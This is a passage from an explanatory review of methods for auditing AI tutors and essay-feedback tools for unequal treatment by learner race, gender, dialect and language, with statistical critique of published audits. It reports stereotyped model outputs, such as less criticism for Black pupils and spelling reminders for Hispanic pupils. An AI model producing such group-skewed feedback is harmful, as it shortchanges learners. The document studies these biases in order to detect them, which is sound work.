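It isn't obvious that a tutor should write African American English at all. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the variety rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used Standard English. The 2026 audit cites other studies in which Black users found corrections hurtful and wanted to decide for themselves when a model used their variety. For most mathematics tutors, understanding learners without correcting their grammar seems a more sensible aim than imitating how they speak.

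### How simulated learners write

When a generator plays the learner, the dialogues may contain few turns that resemble what real children type, in any variety.

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how pupils' turns written by language models differed from real ones, using about 1,900 online chats between middle-school pupils and human mathematics tutors. They gave a model each conversation up to a certain point and had it write the pupil's next turn. Some models had only a prompt, while others were small Llama models fine-tuned on real pupils' turns.

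Real pupils wrote an average of 4.11 words per turn. GPT-4.1, prompted with an example dialogue, averaged 10.89 words, with formal grammar and full punctuation. When one tutor asked whether a pupil was ready to enter an answer, the pupil typed "yes", while a prompted GPT-5 mini produced "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Learner turns in SocraTeach are even longer, though its lessons are of a different kind.

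Prompted models also gave too many correct answers. When a real pupil had made an error, GPT-4.1 with a basic prompt made the same error 2.2% of the time. Even with a summary of the dialogue it was imitating, it did so only 18.7% of the time. This test is strict, because a pupil could plausibly have made a different mistake, but the differences in length and formality don't depend on guessing the pupil's exact reply.

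Fine-tuning brought the style much closer, though it overshot on length, with the best model writing 2.28 words per turn. The fine-tuned models rarely produced typos and wrote in much the same way for every pupil, whereas some real pupils are talkative and others barely reply. Scarlatos and colleagues warn that simulated learners may represent some demographic groups worse than others, but they did not test this.

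A newer model doesn't remove the problem. In *Who Am I?*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 simulate a pupil using examples of that pupil's earlier answers and conversations. Its next turn was of the right type (such as a mathematical answer or a request for information) 49.5% of the time. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reached 64.4% with a written profile of the pupil's knowledge, behaviour and linguistic style. Having a model write both sides also affects the tutor's turns. In the Yunnan comparison, Li, Jiang and colleagues found that human tutors wrote long turns and pupils very short ones, while the simulated pair wrote turns of more similar length.

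#### Second-language learners

In *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked five models to speak English like people whose first language was Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Thai or Urdu. The researchers compared the results with transcripts of real learners' speech on eight features, including tense agreement, pronouns and other reference words, and how speakers make requests.

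The models received either no information about the first language or a detailed prompt with notes on its grammar and a sample conversation in translation. For GPT-4o, the detailed prompt brought the frequency of a feature closer to the human pattern in 45 of 56 combinations of language and feature. For Japanese, the distance from the human pattern for reference words fell from 0.695 to 0.183, where 0 is a perfect match. Quantifiers and numerals, such as *some* and *ten*, moved further from the human pattern in all seven languages.

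Developers could therefore get more realistic second-language turns than a bare prompt produces, but they would have to prepare material for each language. Gao and colleagues measured how often a feature occurred and left its correctness for later work. This gap matters for tutoring because a simulated learner could use the past tense as often as a real learner without making any of the real learner's mistakes with it. The study also relied on GPT-4o to label the features, which it did with 84.1% accuracy in a human check.

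Research on written English suggests that the hard part of simulating students' writing is reproducing their mistakes. *SWIM* (2026), a study of simulated student essays, found that a model fine-tuned on real essays made 84% fewer grammatical errors than real writers when the target was low proficiency, but only 5% fewer at high proficiency. A prompted Claude model roughly matched the overall error rate at low proficiency, but mainly by misspelling words and misusing capitals, and its sentences were much simpler than real ones. A reviewer who only counted errors would accept those essays, but a tutor trained on them would get plenty of practice with spelling and little with the constructions that real beginners struggle with.

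Genuine learner writing is available for some purposes. *StudentSim* (2026) trains its simulated English learners on essays from an online language school with the original errors left in, though outsiders need an academic affiliation and a signed agreement to use the essays. SWIM's fine-tuned model also learned from real writing and still produced too few errors, so developers would do better to put some genuine learner turns directly into the tutoring data.

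#### Dialect speakers

An LLM asked to simulate learners who speak African American English may use features of the dialect more or less often than real speakers do. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compared the output of three models with recorded interviews and tweets by people. In the interviews, negative concord appeared in about 515 of every 10,000 sentences. Llama 3 used it in 231, Gemma 2 in 188 and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Gemma and Llama used *ain't* two to three times as often as the speakers did, while GPT-4o-mini almost never used it.

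These counts are rough, because the program that detected negative concord was wrong on about 3% of sentences and the feature occurs in only about 5%. Still, they suggest that a generator may overuse one well-known word and leave out much of the grammar around it. Negative concord, which all three models underused, is also the feature most strongly associated with a preference for Standard English in the 2026 audit. A tutor trained with generated learners would then get too little practice with the feature it most needs to practice on.

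The models' interviews often featured absent fathers, poverty and street violence, although the prompt had specified only a gender, a city and an African American speaker. The tweets were mostly free of these themes. A developer who adds dialect to make a dataset more inclusive could therefore add stereotypes too, and would need speakers of the dialect to review the result.

#### Testing a tutor with simulated learners

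Developers also use simulated people to test their systems, and this can hide a failure that the training data caused. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined the practice with a shopping assistant instead of a tutor. Real customers and simulated ones carried out the same 18 tasks, such as returning an order, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty. To measure how well simulated customers predicted the results for real ones, the researchers calculated

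error = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at level *i*, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations.

The assistant succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. The prediction error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for both speakers of African American English and participants in India. The gap persisted after adjustment for age, education and experience with AI. However, all the speakers of Standard American English were white and all the speakers of African American English were Black, so the study doesn't show that language caused the whole gap.

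A tutor could fail in the same way. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on AI tutoring, points out that the same simulated interactions may shape both the tutor and the benchmark that evaluates it. If the simulated learners write in Standard English, a tutor could pass every test and still misread a real child who types "It ain't nobody left over."

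## How unequal treatment by an AI tutor is measured

In a counterfactual audit, the auditor gives the tutor many pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue to the learner's group, such as whether the learner is named Marcus or Connor, and compares the replies.

### The steps of an audit

1. Fix the problem, the learner's written work and the tutor's instructions.
2. Change one cue to the learner's group and nothing else.
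3. Generate several replies to each version, because a language model can answer the same input differently each time.
4. Score every reply for the same tutor moves, such as giving a hint or revealing the answer, and hide the cue from whoever does the scoring.
5. For each problem, subtract one group's score from the other's, then test whether the differences lean in one direction.

Subtracting within each problem keeps difficulty from distorting the comparison, since a tutor may reveal more answers to everybody when a problem is hard.

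Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026), in *EduFair-Bench*, applied this design to whole conversations. They used 907 mathematics problems from SocraTeach and 500 questions each in physics and chemistry. They told five tutor models one fact about the learner, such as "Grade 9 female student", and varied gender, immigration background, first language and family income one at a time. Llama 3.1 8B played every learner from the same prompt, which described a struggling, unmotivated pupil and did not mention any group.

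Simulated learners given the same prompt may make different mistakes by the third turn, because each responds to what the tutor has just said. A gap late in the lesson then reflects both the tutor's behaviour and the different path the lesson took. This is fine for comparing whole lessons, but to find out how a tutor responds to identical work, an auditor can stop the conversation at a learner's mistake and generate only the next tutor turn.

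### Choosing a cue

An auditor can signal a learner's group in several ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them using 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. It also asked the models to guess each user's race. The table shows how often two of the models guessed "Black" when the cue was supposed to suggest a Black user. The ranges for names cover three lists of names.

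| Cue | What the model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated identity | A note that the user is, for example, a Black male | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Name | A note with a name such as Tyrone | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | The request itself in African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Conversation history | Earlier chats by a Black user | Under 2% | Under 2% |

**Stated identity** gives the cleanest comparison because it adds a few words to the prompt and changes nothing else. It can also show how a tutor would respond to a demographic field from a school's records. But learners rarely tell a mathematics tutor their race, and developers train models to be careful when someone mentions it. An audit that uses only this cue could therefore miss bias that a subtler cue would trigger.

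**Names** are more realistic, since many tutors know the learner's name. But a name can also suggest age or social class, and a model may have associations with a particular name. Zhao and colleagues used only four names (Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon), so they cannot tell a reaction to Wei from a reaction to Asian boys in general. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 names from each list for every combination of race and gender.

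**Dialect** changes the learner's work as well as the cue, so a different reply may come from a misunderstanding. The difference may also have nothing to do with a guess about race. OLMo 2, the third model in the study, never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect affected its advice more than it affected the other models' advice. Such a difference would still be unequal treatment of learners who write in that dialect, but removing racial stereotypes from the training data might not fix it.

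**Conversation history** resembles the profile a tutor builds of a returning learner, whether the tutor stores it as notes or infers it from old chats. Its weakness is that people's earlier chats also differ in topic and length.

Auditors can also put a cue inside a learner's work, but they need to check whom it describes. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) swapped gendered words in pupils' essays, so that "All he cares about" became "All she cares about". This changes the gender of the person in the essay, who may not be its author. In a separate test, they described the author as John from an all-boys school or Emily from an all-girls school. A difference in that test's results could come from the name, the pronoun or the type of school.

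The choice of cue can reverse an audit's conclusion. Tonneau and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and task, and in eight of them at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) looked for gaps by age, gender and race in 24 comparisons. It found significant gaps in one comparison when the system prompt contained a name, in nine when the model saw a real person's earlier chats, and in 20 when users stated their identity in the message. Neither study tested tutoring, but the results are a good reason to use several cues and report the results for each separately.

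### When adapting to a learner is legitimate

The advice studies used questions whose right answer should not depend on who asks. Tutoring is different because good tutors adapt to learners. In *Marked Pedagogies*, a study of feedback on school essays, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) argue that adapting is not wrong in itself and may be better than ignoring who the learner is. They want developers to say openly what adaptation they intend.

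Suppose a tutor asks, "If 3 more pupils joined the 24, how many would be left over after forming teams of 6?" For a beginner in English, it might write, "Now there are 27 pupils. Each team has 6. How many pupils have no team?" The sentences are simpler, but the learner still has to do the division. If the tutor did the division for the learner, it would be removing the mathematics when the learner needed simpler English.

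A reasonable standard is that the cue should be evidence of what the learner needs, and the adaptation should leave the important work to the learner. A measured level of English meets the first condition, but the name Wei does not. "First language other than English" is weak evidence because many such learners are fluent.

An auditor can test whether an AI tutor treats students unequally by varying the student's name and stated level of English independently, and by scoring reading difficulty separately from tutor moves. If the wording becomes simpler for beginners whatever their names, the tutor is adapting to their English. If it becomes simpler for a student named Wei at every level of English, the tutor is probably relying on a stereotype.

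Auditors also have to interpret which group a gap favors. Zhao and colleagues score a softened correction as better than a blunt one, but Tan and colleagues worry that giving some groups more praise and less criticism can reflect low expectations. An auditor should therefore check whether a gentler reply still tells the learner what to improve.

### Separating the tutor from the simulated learner

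If an audit gives the learner's group to both the tutor and the simulated learner, the learner may behave differently, and the tutor may be responding to that behavior rather than to the group label. A crossed design separates these effects by setting the group in the learner's description independently of the group given to the tutor. The invented figures below show how often a tutor reveals the answer.

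| | Tutor told "girl" | Tutor told "boy" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated girl | 30% | 20% |
| Simulated boy | 26% | 16% |

Telling the tutor that the student is a girl adds 10 percentage points in both rows. The rate is also 4 points higher for the simulated girl than for the simulated boy in both columns, perhaps because the model playing her asks for the answer more often. An audit that only used descriptions matching the simulated student would compare 30% with 16% and attribute all 14 points to the tutor.

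Zhao and colleagues ran this design for gender. They report one set of gaps for matching descriptions and another for conflicting ones, and conclude from the larger gaps in the second set that contradictory information amplifies unequal treatment. That doesn't necessarily follow. If each gap compares the two cells of its kind, as their labels suggest, matching descriptions add the tutor's effect to the learner's, while conflicting ones subtract one from the other. In the example, the gaps would be 14 and 6 points. If the simulated girl instead got 4 points less than the boy, they would be 6 and 14, although the tutor's own bias would still be 10 points. It is safer to calculate the tutor's effect from all four cells:

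½ × [(30 − 20) + (26 − 16)] = 10 points

### Randomness in the replies

A tutor may give Connor a hint and Marcus the answer by chance. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often models' decisions change when the input stays the same. They had an AI medical assistant make six yes-or-no decisions about each of 16 invented cases, and ran every case ten times. Decisions differed between two runs of the same case in 8.7% of comparisons. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

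Many audits report a flip rate, the share of pairs in which changing the cue changes the decision. Let *p* be the probability that a tutor reveals the answer to Connor, and *q* the probability for Marcus. With one reply to each, the expected flip rate is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*q* − *p*)²

When an audit compares a tutor's responses to two versions of a prompt, the expected disagreement rate is the average rate from repeating each version plus the square of the bias, meaning the gap between how often the tutor reveals the answer in each version. If the tutor reveals the answer to Connor 30% of the time and to Marcus 40% of the time, repetition alone produces a disagreement rate of 45%, and the bias raises it to only 46%. An auditor who compared these two disagreement rates could easily conclude that the tutor was fair.

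The bias is much easier to see when the test records which student was given the answer. In 1,000 such pairs, the tutor would reveal the answer only to Marcus about 280 times and only to Connor about 180 times. With no bias, the two counts should be about equal. With enough problems, the test needs only one reply per version, and Zhao and colleagues ran theirs this way. Measuring the bias on any one problem takes repeated replies.

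Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each word, and an auditor can reduce randomness by setting it to zero. In the tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, this removed all disagreement between repeated runs for three of the four models they ran on their own computer. A model hosted by another company still gave different decisions in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority decision from five runs removed 39% of the disagreement in their main model, but a learner receives one reply, not a majority vote. The audit should use the settings that learners will encounter.

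As a check, Du and colleagues submitted 300 essays twice without changing them. They converted each piece of feedback into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between lists. For GPT-5 mini, the average distance was 0.1610 when the two pieces of feedback were matched by essay and 0.1612 after random shuffling. Feedback on the same essay should be much more alike than feedback on different essays, so the matching may have gone wrong. Until someone explains this result, the check gives little reason to trust their other comparisons.

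### AI judges

An audit may produce too many replies for people to score. Zhao and colleagues used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to label each tutor turn. The labels covered whether the tutor recognised a mistake, leaked the answer, broke the task into steps, left the learner with something to do, and corrected gently. They gave the model the whole conversation and instructed it to ignore the learner's background.

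To validate these labels, three researchers independently scored 180 turns from 18 conversations without knowing which learner group the tutor had been told about. Their agreement with one another ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00. Both ranges are high, but Zhao and colleagues do not break them down by learner group, and 18 conversations would be too few to compare nine groups reliably.

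The judge also mistakenly credited one tutor with setting a task. The tutor had asked, "Can you recall why we call it 'supercritical'?" but gave the reason in the same turn, and the human scorers saw that this left the learner nothing to do. Zhao and colleagues argue that such errors affect both groups equally and so cannot create a gap between them.

This is true only if the tutor answers its own questions equally often for both groups. If it answered them more often for Marcus than for Connor, the judge would still give both learners the same credit, which would hide the unequal treatment. Validation should therefore include many examples from each group, especially of the tutor moves that the judge tends to misread. In a dialect audit, people who speak the dialect should do some of the scoring, because the judge may misunderstand the same sentences that the tutor does.

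Zhao and colleagues also used four measures that don't require a judge: the number of tutor turns, words per turn, the share of turns with a question mark, and the ratio of the tutor's words to the learner's. These counts are reliable, but they don't distinguish a useful question from "Does that make sense?"

### Rank-biserial correlation for tutor moves

Zhao and colleagues compared tutor moves using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction of each paired difference and its rank by size. For example, an auditor could measure the percentage of tutor turns that contain a guiding question and subtract Marcus's percentage from Connor's on each of five problems, which gives five paired differences.

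| Difference in percentage points | +20 | +10 | +5 | −15 | +25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank, ignoring the sign | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

W+ is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences, 4 + 2 + 1 + 5 = 12. W− is the sum for the negative ones, which is 3. The rank-biserial correlation is

r = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−) = (12 − 3) / (12 + 3) = 0.6

The value of r runs from −1, when every difference favours Marcus, to +1, when every difference favours Connor. Five problems are too few to establish a bias, because if the sign of each difference were random, 10 of the 32 possible patterns would give an r of at least 0.6 in either direction.

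The correlation measures how consistently the differences lean one way, not how large they are. Dividing all five differences by ten would leave r at 0.6. The correlation also excludes problems that showed no difference, so r would still be 0.6 if a tutor treated Connor and Marcus identically on another 895 problems. An audit should therefore report the average difference in percentage points and the number of non-zero pairs alongside r.

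### Why averages of absolute r mislead

Auditors often want one figure for a tutor's overall bias. Zhao and colleagues average the absolute value of r across groups or tutor moves, so that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. But this also keeps chance differences from canceling, so the average stays above zero even for a perfectly fair tutor.

The size of this noise floor follows from a short calculation. Take *n* non-zero differences with no ties. If the tutor is fair, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the difference with rank *i* adds either +*i* or −*i* to W+ − W−. The variance of that sum is

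1² + 2² + … + *n*² = *n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1) / 6

The denominator of r is always *n*(*n* + 1) / 2. Dividing the variance by the square of the denominator gives

variance of r = 2(2*n* + 1) / [3*n*(*n* + 1)] ≈ 4 / (3*n*)

For large *n*, r roughly follows a normal curve centred on zero, and the average distance from the centre of such a curve is about 0.798 standard deviations. Therefore

average |r| ≈ 0.798 × √(4 / (3*n*)) ≈ 0.92 / √*n*

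Chance alone produces an average |r| of about 0.09 with 100 non-zero pairs and about 0.04 with 500. Ties lower this average somewhat, but never below about 0.80 / √*n*, where *n* is the number of non-zero pairs. Averaging over more groups makes the result steadier but no closer to zero.

Zhao and colleagues treat an |r| of 0.10 as large enough to matter in practice. With 100 untied pairs, a fair tutor would reach that level by chance in about 39% of comparisons. They do not report how many pairs were untied. To save money, they tested GPT-5-mini on only 30% of the questions. If the share of untied pairs was the same for every tutor, chance alone would typically produce an |r| about 1.8 times as large for GPT-5-mini as for the others, which could make it look less fair.

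The confidence intervals in their appendix don't resolve this. In at least 20 of them, the distance from r to either end is 0.10 + 0.40|r|, capped at 0.28, regardless of the number of questions. Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the questions, would generally be narrower with more data. Under this formula, an interval excludes zero whenever |r| exceeds about 0.17, so checking whether it excludes zero only applies a fixed cut-off and doesn't test whether chance could explain the gap.

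Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the problem affects many summaries of differences between groups. For the variance, they give an exact relation:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

To correct for this, an auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. For r, the auditor can instead randomly swap the two group labels within each problem, recalculate the whole average, and repeat thousands of times. The results show what a fair tutor would score on the same data, including its ties and zeros.

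Testing many separate gaps can also produce false alarms. Five tutors, three subjects, four attributes and nine measures make 540 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 27 would look significant even if every tutor were fair. Auditors can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported gaps that are false alarms. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports a medical audit in which none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after this correction.

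A non-significant result doesn't prove equal treatment, so Young and Matthews also tested whether each gap was small enough to disregard. They ruled out differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale, but their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions to prescribe opioids. A tutor audit should state how large a gap it could have missed.

### Log-odds for wording

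A fixed list of tutor moves can miss differences that nobody thought to look for. The "marked words" method can find such differences by comparing how often each word appears in replies to two groups. Tan and colleagues applied it to feedback from four models on 600 eighth-grade essays, changing only the description of the pupil.

Raw ratios are unreliable for rare words. A word that appears twice for girls and once for boys has doubled in frequency, but this means very little. The method therefore adds a prior, a set of imaginary extra counts that pulls the two frequencies towards each other. Let *a* and *b* be a word's counts in the two sets of feedback, *A* and *B* the total words in each set, α the word's prior count, and α₀ the sum of all prior counts. The difference in log-odds is

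δ = log[(*a* + α) / (*A* + α₀ − *a* − α)] − log[(*b* + α) / (*B* + α₀ − *b* − α)]

Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

z = δ / √[1 / (*a* + α) + 1 / (*b* + α)]

Tan and colleagues based the prior on the two sets combined. Suppose each set has 10,000 words, and "love" appears 80 times for girls and 40 times for boys. If the combined counts are used directly as the prior, α is 120 and α₀ is 20,000, so δ is about 0.22 and z is 2.1. A word that appears twice for girls and once for boys has almost the same δ, but its z is only 0.3. Tan and colleagues kept words that had a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 and appeared at least 30 times, so they would keep "love" and discard the rare word.

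With a prior as strong as the one in this example, the 1.96 threshold is strict. If every word were an independent observation, fewer than 1 in 1,000 words with no real difference would pass it. Tan and colleagues also kept only words that passed for more than one model. But a model may repeat a phrase throughout its comments on one essay, so the words are not independent, and chance differences can be larger than the formula assumes. Swapping the labels within essays would be a better test here too.

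A list of words doesn't show whether one group received worse feedback, because "I love this example" may come before excellent advice. Tan and colleagues therefore read the comments and classified each word by whether it concerned the content of the feedback, the judgement of the writing or the way the model addressed the pupil.

They also calculated what percentage of the feedback consisted of the 20 most distinctive words for a group. Using the same feedback to choose the words and calculate the percentage exaggerates the difference, because the words are chosen for being more common in that group's feedback. In their test with names, they avoided this problem by applying the word lists to newly generated feedback, and found smaller and less consistent effects.

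## What audits of AI tutors and feedback tools have found

Most published audits have found some difference in how AI tools respond to different groups of learners. However, the direction of the difference often changed with the model or the subject, and several tests found no difference. The table lists the main audits. In the last one, models checked past lessons for stereotypes, so it did not test how the models teach.

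| Audit | What the AI did | Models | Released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | Tutored a simulated learner | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, TutorRL-7B, DeepSeek-R1 70B, GPT-5-mini | 2024–2025 |
| Tan and colleagues | Commented on essays | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | 2023–2024 |
| Du and colleagues | Commented on essays | Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini | 2024–2025 |
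| *LLMs are Biased Teachers* | Chose or wrote explanations | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and six others | 2024 (main three) |
| *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases* | Looked for stereotypes in lessons | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 |

None of these audits covers a model released in 2026, so the results may not apply to tutors built today. TutorRL-7B is the only specialised tutor in the table, and the others are prompted general-purpose models.

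### Lessons in mathematics and science

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest audit. Every tutor had instructions to guide the learner without giving away the answer, and lessons could last up to ten turns.

The table below shows the average absolute rank-biserial correlation |r| for each kind of cue about the learner, taken over the five tutor moves and three subjects. The averages were calculated from the figures in the paper's appendix.

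| Tutor | Gender | Family income | First language | Immigration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.057 | 0.079 | 0.063 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.093 | 0.078 | 0.153 | 0.056 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.179 | 0.164 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.094 |
| All five | 0.084 | 0.102 | 0.120 | 0.097 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and immigration cues produce larger gaps than gender and income. The three largest gaps for a single subject, all in physics, fit this conclusion: 0.281 (DeepSeek) and 0.206 (GPT-5-mini) for first language, and 0.216 (DeepSeek) for immigration. But the averages support it only for first language. The average gap for immigration is slightly smaller than the one for income. Without DeepSeek, immigration has the smallest average gap of the four, at 0.081, while first language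 and income tie at 0.106.

DeepSeek-R1 70B is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on text generated by its larger R1 model. The audit did not include the original Llama model, so it cannot show whether this fine-tuning caused DeepSeek-R1 70B's large gaps.

The values behind DeepSeek's 0.281 have different signs, so even that figure doesn't mean that DeepSeek taught one language group worse throughout. They are −0.632 for recognising mistakes, −0.164 for gentle correction, −0.137 for leaking the answer, +0.233 for breaking the task into steps and +0.239 for leaving the learner something to do. The group whose mistakes DeepSeek recognised more often therefore got fewer guiding questions. GPT-5-mini had similarly mixed results in physics. The tables don't show which group a positive value favours or give differences in percentage points, so a reader can't tell which learners lost out or by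 how much.

The direction of the gaps also varied between models and subjects. TutorRL's gap between language groups in recognising physics mistakes was +0.395, opposite in direction to DeepSeek's. GPT-5-mini's gap between income groups in recognising mistakes was −0.312 in chemistry and +0.346 in physics. A fixed stereotype about poorer learners would probably have produced gaps in the same direction in two sciences taught to the same grade.

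#### Comparison with chance

Chance may explain some of this instability. The number of words per tutor turn provides the clearest check, because two lessons rarely have exactly the same average, so nearly every pair counts. By chance alone, a tutor with no bias would have an average |r| of about 0.03 in mathematics and 0.04 in the sciences. For GPT-5-mini, which answered fewer questions, these values would be about 0.06 and 0.08.

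The four other tutors had averages of 0.025 to 0.051 in mathematics and 0.029 to 0.090 in the sciences, and GPT-5-mini's were between 0.083 and 0.088. Most of these are slightly above chance, and only DeepSeek's 0.090 in physics is far above it. The tutors generally didn't write much more for one group than for another, whatever else they did differently.

The tutor moves are harder to check because the number of tied pairs is unknown. Across all tutors, subjects and cues, the average |r| for moves is 0.10. Fair tutors would also average 0.10 if only about 65 to 85 pairs in each comparison differed.

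The paper's appendix gives 300 confidence intervals for tutor moves after a stated cue, and 56 of them exclude zero. If the intervals were sound, about 15 would exclude zero by chance. But the intervals come from a fixed formula, so 56 is only the number of correlations that exceeded about 0.17.

Thirty-six of those 56 concern recognising a mistake or correcting it gently. These two moves apply only when the learner has just made a mistake, and a competent tutor may do both nearly every time. If so, few pairs would differ, and large correlations could easily arise by chance. With 25 differing pairs, even a correlation of −0.632 could occur by chance somewhere among 300 comparisons. It could also reflect a real and serious gap. The published figures aren't enough to tell which, but the raw data could be.

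The audit found the least evidence of differences between groups in how often tutors leaked the answer, which is perhaps the most direct way for a tutor to deprive a learner of practice. Only three of the 60 intervals for this move exclude zero, all of them for GPT-5-mini, the tutor with the smallest sample. However, Zhao and colleagues told the AI judge to record a leak whenever it was in doubt. This could have hidden differences if the judge recorded leaks in most lessons for every group.

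Llama 3.1 8B also did well when given stated identities, with only one of its 12 averages, for first language in chemistry, exceeding 0.10. Zhao and colleagues describe it as the smallest and most consistent model, though Qwen2.5-7B and TutorRL-7B are slightly smaller. They conclude that a tutor's ability and its fairness are largely unrelated. Five tutors are too few to establish that, but a school has no reason, based on these results, to assume that a more capable model will be fairer.

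#### The effect of training for pedagogy

TutorRL-7B allows a closer comparison because its developers started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained it further with rewards for good tutoring. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this training "redistributes rather than removes bias". In physics, the average gap in gentle correction fell from 0.294 to 0.163, while the gap in recognising mistakes rose from 0.150 to 0.212. The gap between language groups rose in every subject:

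| Subject | Qwen2.5-7B | TutorRL-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.069 | 0.144 |
| Chemistry | 0.114 | 0.177 |
| Physics | 0.081 | 0.137 |

However, TutorRL's average gap across all four cues and three subjects was slightly smaller than Qwen's, at 0.095 compared with 0.113. In chemistry, the gap in recognising mistakes fell from 0.239 to 0.126, a larger change than the rise in physics. Many of these changes could be due to chance, and one pair of models isn't enough to establish what training for pedagogy does in general. Still, a developer could have learned little from an audit of Qwen about which gaps to expect in TutorRL.

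#### Names and conflicting descriptions

When a name was the only cue to identity, the gaps in tutor moves averaged 0.142 in physics but only 0.074 in mathematics and 0.071 in chemistry. In physics, names that differed in both gender and ethnicity usually had more effect than names that differed in one. Llama had the largest average gap, 0.205, although it had reacted least to stated identities, so an audit that used only stated identities would have made it look safer than the name test suggests.

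Zhao and colleagues report that names affected GPT-5-mini's responses less than stated identities did, but their averages show this only in physics (0.133 for names and 0.162 for stated identities). In mathematics both averages were 0.067, and in chemistry names had slightly more effect (0.125 against 0.115). The comparisons have no confidence intervals and use only four names.

In the last test, the tutor's information about the learner's gender either matched or contradicted the simulated learner's own description. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the average gap was larger when the two conflicted than when they matched. For Qwen in mathematics, it was 0.238 with conflicting information and 0.073 with matching information. For GPT-5-mini in physics, it was 0.290 and 0.165. In the other four combinations, the two conditions differed by at most 0.043.

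These gaps combine the effects of the tutor and the simulated learner, so the contradiction may not have changed how the tutors taught. The paper gives only averages of absolute values, which can't separate the two effects.

### Feedback on school essays

Essay feedback gives a model more opportunity to mention the learner's background than a physics question does. Tan and colleagues used 600 essays. Half argued about whether a school should require community service, and half argued that a face-like landform on Mars is natural. A basic prompt told the model to act as an English teacher and comment on particular passages. The other prompts added one sentence about the pupil, saying for example that the pupil was Black, female or unmotivated.

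The table covers the 20 most distinctive words for each description. It shows what percentage of the counted words they made up with the basic prompt, and how many percentage points that share changed when the description was added, after adjusting for the essay's score and the author's real background.

| Description | Basic prompt | Change with this description | Change with the opposite or majority description |
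| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-achieving | 10.6% | +2.4 | −4.3 (high-achieving) |
| English language learner | 4.9% | +3.8 | Not tested |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | +3.3 | Not tested |
| Black | 1.0% | +1.9 | +0.4 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.0 | +0.3 (White) |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.4 | +0.3 (White) |
| Female | 6.1% | +0.6 | −0.4 (male) |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | +4.3 | +1.0 (motivated) |

The increase is 180% for Black pupils, because the words were rare to begin with, but only about 9% for girls. The way the researchers chose the words somewhat exaggerates all the increases.

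Feedback for Black pupils more often contained "powerful" and "experience" and less often "evidence", "claim" and "unclear". Feedback for Hispanic pupils resembled feedback for English language learners, with reminders about capital letters and standard spelling, even though the essays were the same and the prompt gave only an ethnicity. White pupils received more advice to avoid the first person and add evidence. GPT-4o's feedback for one Asian pupil described capitalising "I" as a way to show "self-respect", and GPT-3.5's feedback for a girl used the phrase "girls like us".

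Tan and colleagues conclude that Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated and learning-disabled pupils received more praise and less constructive criticism. They base this on the word lists and their own close reading of the comments. They did not count the criticisms in each set of comments or ask independent teachers to rate the advice. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the emphasis changed than that the quality fell, although pupils learning to write arguments are probably worse off if they get less feedback about evidence.

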